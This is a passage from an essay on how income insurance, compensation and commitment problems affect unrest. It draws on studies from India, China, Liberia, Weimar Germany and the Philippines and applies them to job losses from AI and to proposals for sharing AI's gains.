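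People took up more of the guaranteed work when the rains failed, which suggests they used it as insurance. Laborers who never joined also benefited, because farm wages fell less than before in dry years. According to The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance*, violence fell most clearly in the north and east, where a Maoist insurgency has lasted more than 30 years. SabrangIndia adds that the gains were largest in the districts where farm work depends most on the monsoon.

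Fetzer compared how strongly violence responded to rain before and after the scheme began. A general decline in the insurgency could not easily explain a weaker response, since it would lower violence in wet and dry years alike. But Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann (2017) compared districts just above and just below the cutoff for joining early, and found evidence that the scheme increased violence in the short run. The police carried out more attacks, perhaps because villagers who valued the scheme told them more about the rebels.

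A laborer who knows that work will be available has less to fear from a bad monsoon, but the study links violence to rain that had already failed. India's weather service forecasts the monsoon each spring and is often wrong. If violence used to rise after forecasts of poor rain even when the rains were normal, and stopped doing so once the job guarantee existed, fear would be the more likely explanation.

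Sweet potatoes gave Chinese peasants a similar kind of insurance centuries earlier. Jia (2014), in *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, studied 267 prefectures over four centuries. Before sweet potatoes arrived, an exceptional drought raised the chance of a peasant revolt by about 0.7 percentage points, to more than twice its average level. Afterward, a similar drought raised it by only about 0.2 points.

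Sweet potatoes survive drought and grow in poor, sandy soil. Peasants could plant them between seasons of rice and wheat without giving up either crop. In a working paper, Jia (2011) explains that Chinese merchants working in Southeast Asia brought the plant home. According to the paper, its spread from south to north had more to do with location than with a province's wealth or history of revolt. The Qing dynasty also built state granaries, which might have reduced unrest without any new crop. Jia doubts this because other research found no link between the weather and how often the state gave relief.

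The crop probably made peasants safer without making them much richer. China's population grew from around 65 million in 1398 to about 430 million by 1850, and the extra people may have eaten most of the extra food. If so, revolts after droughts became rarer because people had something to eat in the worst years, even though they were about as poor as before in normal years.

Jia warns against concluding that new technology always brings peace. Even the poorest peasant could afford to plant sweet potatoes. By contrast, the activist Vandana Shiva argued that the high-yield crops of India's Green Revolution led to violence in the 1980s because they mainly helped richer farmers. In this respect, AI would be like sweet potatoes if ordinary people could earn more by using it, and like Shiva's account of the Green Revolution if most of the gains went to people who were already wealthy.

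### Payments that had not yet arrived

The most direct evidence on expected income comes from Liberia, whose civil wars ended in 2003. Years later, many former fighters still lived by illegal mining or by tapping rubber on plantations they had occupied. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) tested a program meant to draw such men into lawful work. It included counseling and a few months of residential training in farming, followed by tools and supplies worth about $125. A lottery decided which of the more than 1,000 men in the study received an offer.

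During the study, a disputed election led to war in neighboring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters came looking for experienced Liberian fighters. The researchers could therefore observe how men with and without the program responded to a real chance to fight for money.

Fourteen months after the program ended, men who had accepted the offer were farming more and earning more from it. They spent fewer hours on illegal work, though many still did some. They were also less interested in the war. In a draft of the study, Blattman and Annan (2014) estimated a 24 percent reduction in their dealings with recruiters.

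Some of the men never received their tools and supplies because of a problem with deliveries, and the program told them to expect cash later. These men reduced their illegal and mercenary activities the most, even though they had gained less from the program so far than the men whose supplies had arrived. This suggests that current income was not all that mattered, because if it were, the men still waiting for cash should have been easier to recruit.

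A promised payment can deter a man from leaving to fight more than money he already has, because he may lose the payment if he goes. Suppose a recruiter offers $100 for two months of fighting, and a man earns $30 a month at home. The table excludes the danger of fighting and assumes that anyone who leaves forfeits the promised payment.

| Situation | Value of staying two months | Value of leaving to fight |
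|---|---|---|
| No program | $60 | $100 |
| Supplies received, which raise earnings by $10 a month | $80 | $100 |
| $50 payment promised and fully trusted | $110 | $100 |
| $50 payment promised, but the man sees only a 60 percent chance of getting it | $90 | $100 |

Only the man who fully trusts the promise does better by staying, though in this example it would be enough to think the promise had more than an 80 percent chance of being kept. A man who has already received $50 in cash can take it with him, so the money does not change his choice unless he invests it in something that makes staying more profitable.

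The comparison between these men and the rest is less reliable than the main result, because the lottery did not decide who would have to wait. The researchers also relied on what the men told them, and men hoping for a payment had an extra reason to say they were avoiding recruiters. The study measured interest in fighting and contact with recruiters, rather than whether the men went to war.

The waiting men expected a gain, whereas people who fear for their jobs expect a loss. Opportunity cost works the same way in both cases, since people compare two futures. But a loss may also cause anger and shame, which a promised payment might not remove.

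Blattman and Annan also concluded that training without tools or money had little effect. This is a warning for governments preparing for AI, because members of parliament propose training for displaced workers about ten times as often as compensation.

### Spending cuts in Germany

Heinrich Brüning, Germany's chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut public support during a depression. In five emergency decrees, his government reduced civil servants' pay and unemployment benefits, stopped public construction, and raised taxes. By July 1932, the Nazis' share of the vote had reached 37.3 percent.

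Gregori Galofré-Vilà, Christopher Meissner, Martin McKee and David Stuckler (2021) examined whether the cuts contributed to the Nazis' gains by comparing changes in the Nazi vote across 98 cities and more than 1,000 districts in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazis gained more where local spending fell further or income tax rates rose more. A one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with a Nazi vote 2 to 5 percentage points higher, depending on the measure and the elections.

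A city in deeper economic trouble might both cut spending and vote for the Nazis, so a link between the two could be due to the Depression rather than austerity. The national government reduced its payments to all cities, but some relied on these payments more than others, so the researchers compared cities by how much they relied on them. If national payments fall by 20 percent, a city that gets 40 percent of its budget from them loses 8 percent of its budget, while a city that gets 10 percent loses 2 percent. If cities' reliance on these payments in 1929 was related to later changes in the Nazi vote only through the cuts, then the difference in those changes between more and less reliant cities shows the effect of the cuts.

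They also compared neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different budgets, and found the same pattern. Cuts to health and welfare were most strongly linked to Nazi gains. Death rates rose more where this spending fell more, and accounting for deaths weakened the link between spending and votes. This suggests that the cuts increased Nazi support partly by causing real suffering, so the study is weaker evidence about fear. The Nazis also made use of the cuts. Shortly after the last decree, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that the decree would help the party win.

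The estimates are hard to scale up to the whole country. Comparisons between cities leave out harm that all cities suffered equally, and that harm seems to have been large. *Fatal Austerity* (Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Brüning's decrees reduced German output by more than 4 percent and put almost two million more people out of work. But unemployed workers tended to turn to the Communists, so we can't assume that most of them voted for Hitler.

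Historians have argued more about whether Brüning had a choice than about this link. The economic historian Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that the government could not have spent more because nobody would lend to it. Another historian wrote in 2014 that France had offered loans, but Borchardt replied in *Eine Alternative zu Brünings Sparkurs?* (2015) that France had made no such offer. Ho, Lin and Yeh, in *The Borchardt Hypothesis*, think Brüning had more choice than Borchardt allows. In their model, letting the currency float would have halved the fall in output between 1930 and 1932 without causing high inflation, though it would have worked only if Germany's creditors had cooperated.

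This dispute affects what other governments can learn from the finding that areas with harsher cuts voted more for the Nazis, but not the finding itself. If Borchardt is right, a government may be unable to protect people once a crisis has begun, so it has to arrange the money beforehand. Mass job losses from AI could cause similar trouble for a government that relies mostly on wage taxes, because its revenue would fall just as more people needed help.

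### Sharing coal and steel

France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years, and coal and steel were essential to their armies. French steelworks needed coal from the Ruhr valley in western Germany, which French troops had occupied in 1923 when Germany fell behind on its reparations. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority, to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

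The following year, six countries signed a 50-year treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. They abolished tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves and barred sellers from charging foreign buyers more because of their nationality. An independent High Authority could fine companies that broke the rules, and a court settled disputes. The treaty gave France secure access to German coal and freed West Germany from the controls that the Allies had imposed on its industry alone.

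The European Coal and Steel Community addressed a commitment problem between France and West Germany. In 1950, West Germany was weak but likely to recover, and France could not be sure that a stronger Germany would keep selling it coal. Outside institutions made it harder for Germany to break a promise to do so, and German firms would lose access to markets if the system collapsed.

The European Coal and Steel Community's contribution to peace is impossible to measure, because there was only one such community and much else had changed. American troops were stationed in West Germany, which had no army until 1955, and France and West Germany feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other. The historian Alan Milward argued that governments joined to pursue their national interests rather than to overcome them. The community may still have helped, since a peace that serves both sides'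 interests is more likely to last.

The treaty also gave workers an enforceable promise of help if new technology displaced them, and it did so before most of them lost their jobs. If new processes or equipment caused unusually large job losses in coal or steel, the High Authority could help pay for temporary allowances, relocation and retraining, normally only if the national government paid at least as much.

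A pool for computer chips or AI systems would be harder to arrange than one for coal. Inspectors could count tons of coal, and a ton was worth about the same to either country. Agreements between AI powers would have to cover software that people can copy in secret, and a small lead in that software might be very valuable.

### When aid led to more violence

Helping poor people does not always reduce violence. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston (2014) studied a Philippine program that paid for small projects such as roads, wells and clinics. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in a province could take part, so they compared municipalities just inside the cutoff with those just outside it. Those that barely qualified had many more deaths and injuries from conflict, mostly because insurgents attacked government forces. Much of the increase came while officials were still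 preparing the projects. The researchers concluded that insurgents wanted to stop the program before it made the government more popular.

In 2016, the same three researchers reported the opposite result for a Philippine program that gave cash to poor families who sent their children to school and health checkups. A lottery decided which villages received the cash first, and those villages had fewer violent incidents and less insurgent influence than the others. Cash may have been harder to sabotage because it reached families directly, without months of public meetings or a building to attack.

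Evidence from Niger shows that this explanation is incomplete. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) found that a government program of cash payments there did not reduce violence. The program chose by lottery among nearly 4,000 villages over seven years, according to an earlier version of the paper. In the short term, the payments raised the chance of a conflict event by 0.63 percentage points, largely because foreign rebel groups carried out terrorist attacks. These groups did not depend on recruiting the recipients, so making them better off would not have weakened the groups much.

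Researchers also disagree about food aid. The United States sends more wheat abroad after large American harvests, and Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2014) used these harvests to estimate how food aid affects conflict in the countries that receive it. They found that aid made civil conflicts more common and longer, though it did not clearly start new ones. One possible reason is that armed groups steal the food or demand a share of it.

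Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett replied that the result was probably a coincidence of long trends. American wheat production and civil conflict both rose and later fell, so comparing their movements can suggest a link where none exists. The same method would also show an apparent effect of other things that rose and fell over those decades. This is a serious objection, and the cross-country evidence that food aid prolongs wars is weak, even if fighters have stolen aid in some wars.

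Armed groups are unlikely to attack offices that pay unemployment benefits in rich countries, so the Philippine and Nigerien results matter more for poor countries where rebels are already active and AI might eliminate jobs in call centers and other export services. In those countries, the way a government delivers help could matter as much as the amount it spends.

### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

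On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and technology experts published a warning that governments need to prepare for AI. China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) lists more than a dozen Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

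The three-point statement is about how quickly AI may force societies to adapt. It does not endorse a particular policy or predict violence. One signatory, the economist Anton Korinek, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu compared the danger to what robots did to manufacturing, but in a shorter time. Speed matters for conflict because insurance has to be in place before people suffer losses, and the German case suggests that it may be hard to create in an emergency.

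Most current proposals take one of three forms. One is an income guarantee, which would give people money whether or not they work. It would reduce the loss they have to fear, much as India's scheme did, and officials would not have to decide whether AI caused each job loss.

There is little evidence yet that regular cash payments would change anyone's politics. In a large American trial, a nonprofit gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues (2024) found hardly any effect on recipients' political views or participation. But the money was an unexpected gain, so the trial could not show how someone who had lost a good salary would react to getting part of it back.

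Public stakes in AI wealth would instead make citizens part owners. A government could buy or tax shares in AI companies and pay out the returns, as Alaska has done with part of its oil revenue since 1982. Under a related proposal from 2020, the windfall clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any extremely large future profits. A company that promised 20 percent of its annual profits above $1 trillion and then earned $1.5 trillion in a year would owe $100 billion, or only about $12 for each person in the world. To replace wages, such a promise would have to cover many companies and much more of their profit.

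A large public fund could also become something to fight over, as in the rapacity effect. Whoever controlled the government would control the fund, so political losers would have more to fear. Equal payments to every citizen would reduce that danger if a new government could not easily change the rules.

Job protection would slow or limit the replacement of workers, for example by taxing automation or restricting dismissals. A 1960 agreement between dockworkers and employers on the American West Coast shows that protection need not prevent new technology. The union let employers introduce machines, and in return the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the machines. The union made this agreement while it could still close the ports. The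 agreement did less for casual workers, who were not full union members. A long strike followed in 1971, after shipping containers had changed the work much further.

Protecting existing employees from losing their jobs to AI could have a similar drawback. So far, employment has lagged mainly among young people whom firms did not hire, so a ban on dismissals would not help them. It could even make firms more reluctant to hire.

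### Money and status

Income support may fail to calm people who fear losing their place in society. Jacobs found that about one worker in five would refuse to quit even for 120 percent of their salary, and some researchers think voters turn to the radical right more because they have lost status than because they have lost income.

An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh gives some reason for concern about giving people money without work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees paid work and others a similar amount of money without work. Work improved mental health considerably more than money alone, and two-thirds of those who had worked were willing to continue for a week without pay. The refugees had not chosen to be idle and could not easily change that, so people in a rich country with free time and money might react differently. The study also did not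 measure hostility or violence.

Policies may prevent violence without replacing everything people lose. In China, well-off families fed sweet potatoes to their pigs, and poor people ate them mainly when they could not get rice or wheat. Sweet potatoes brought no prestige, yet revolts after droughts became rarer once farmers grew the crop. But those peasants had been facing hunger, and someone whose main complaint is that nobody needs him any more may find the comparison insulting.

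Public jobs might help with both problems, since they provide income and something to do. India's job guarantee offered work rather than cash, but no study has compared its effect on violence with that of an equally generous payment. If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, people might see publicly funded work as pretend work. That objection would apply less to caring for others, or to work that customers prefer a person to do.

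### Promises made before the loss

A policy can reduce fear only if people believe that it will still exist when they need it. In the earlier example of the OECD's measure of insecurity, workers with a 10 percent risk of unemployment faced an expected loss of 4 percent of earnings. If a government promises to raise their benefits from 60 to 80 percent of lost pay and everyone believes it, the expected loss falls to 2 percent. If workers see only an even chance that the promise will survive, it falls to

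0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.03

or 3 percent. The government has to pay the full cost if it keeps its word, but half of the reassurance is missing in the meantime.

Alaska's experience shows why people might doubt that an AI dividend would last. The state had paid a popular oil dividend under a formula for decades. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not guarantee payment, because the legislature has to approve the money each year. People who depended on an AI dividend for most of their income would lose much more from a similar cut than Alaskans did.

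In experiments, Granulo and colleagues found that thinking about AI replacing workers lowered trust in democracy. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may therefore be the hardest for politicians to reassure, even though they need reassurance most.

Governments could start small payments before many jobs disappear, so people could see the system working. They could also make the payments rise automatically as wages fall as a share of national income, so parliaments would not have to act during a crisis. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than payments, but poor owners might sell them early, and a determined government could still seize them.

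### What happens when workers are no longer needed

Some writers doubt that the rich and powerful would keep sharing. Employers once needed people's labor, and governments needed their taxes and military service, so people could demand something in return. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. The poor could not have trusted elites to keep a promise of help once the danger had passed, but the vote gave them some power to enforce it.

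The Captain Swing riots fit this account. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the reform the next year. It gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to the farm laborers who had rioted.

War may also have led countries to tax the rich more. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), found that countries raised these taxes most when they sent huge armies to fight in the two world wars. They argue that people thought it fair for the rich to pay more when ordinary people had to risk their lives. That argument would be harder to make if drones and robots did the fighting.

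In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI would remove much of this leverage. They compare it to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't need a healthy, educated workforce to tax. In their account, AI would replace junior employees first, mostly through slower hiring, and then more senior ones until companies needed hardly anyone. Income would come from owning machines and resources, and governments and companies would lose their incentive to care about most people.

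*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. A state that collected its taxes from AI companies and used AI to run its offices and police would depend less on the public's cooperation. Voters might keep their formal rights while politicians had less and less reason to respond to them. If either argument is right, an income guarantee could calm people for a while but leave them dependent on the goodwill of those who pay for it.

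Democracies already support many people who can't threaten a strike or serve in an army, including retired and severely disabled people. They do so partly because these people and their families vote, and partly because most citizens think it is right. Defenders of the pessimistic view can answer that workers still fund this support and have the power to protect it, so current pensions do not show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

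Norway is a stronger objection, because it became rich from oil and still treats its citizens well. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, whereas many countries that suffered from the resource curse already had weak institutions. This suggests democracies might survive the AI transition if their institutions are strong when it begins. However, Norway still needed its people to work and pay taxes, so it is only a partial test.

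Sharing could also become cheap. If it takes 60 units a year to support everyone, that is 30 percent of an economy that produces 200 units but only 6 percent of one that produces 1,000. A little generosity or fear of unrest might then be enough to persuade the owners to share. But they would still need a reason to do so, and rulers of some oil states have kept their people poor even though they could easily have afforded to support them.

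Drago and Laine don't regard the outcome as inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, to spread control of AI widely, and to make institutions more democratic. They would also strengthen defenses against AI disasters, so that governments had less reason to concentrate control. The first remedy is hard to reconcile with their prediction that competition will force firms to replace people as soon as machines are cheaper and better. Tools that help workers would protect them only while they still added something to what the machines could do alone.

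If workers are going to lose much of their leverage, the commitment problem implies that they would do best to bargain early, as the dockworkers did in 1960. But unlike the dockworkers, most have not yet seen the machines arrive, and many do not expect to lose their own jobs.
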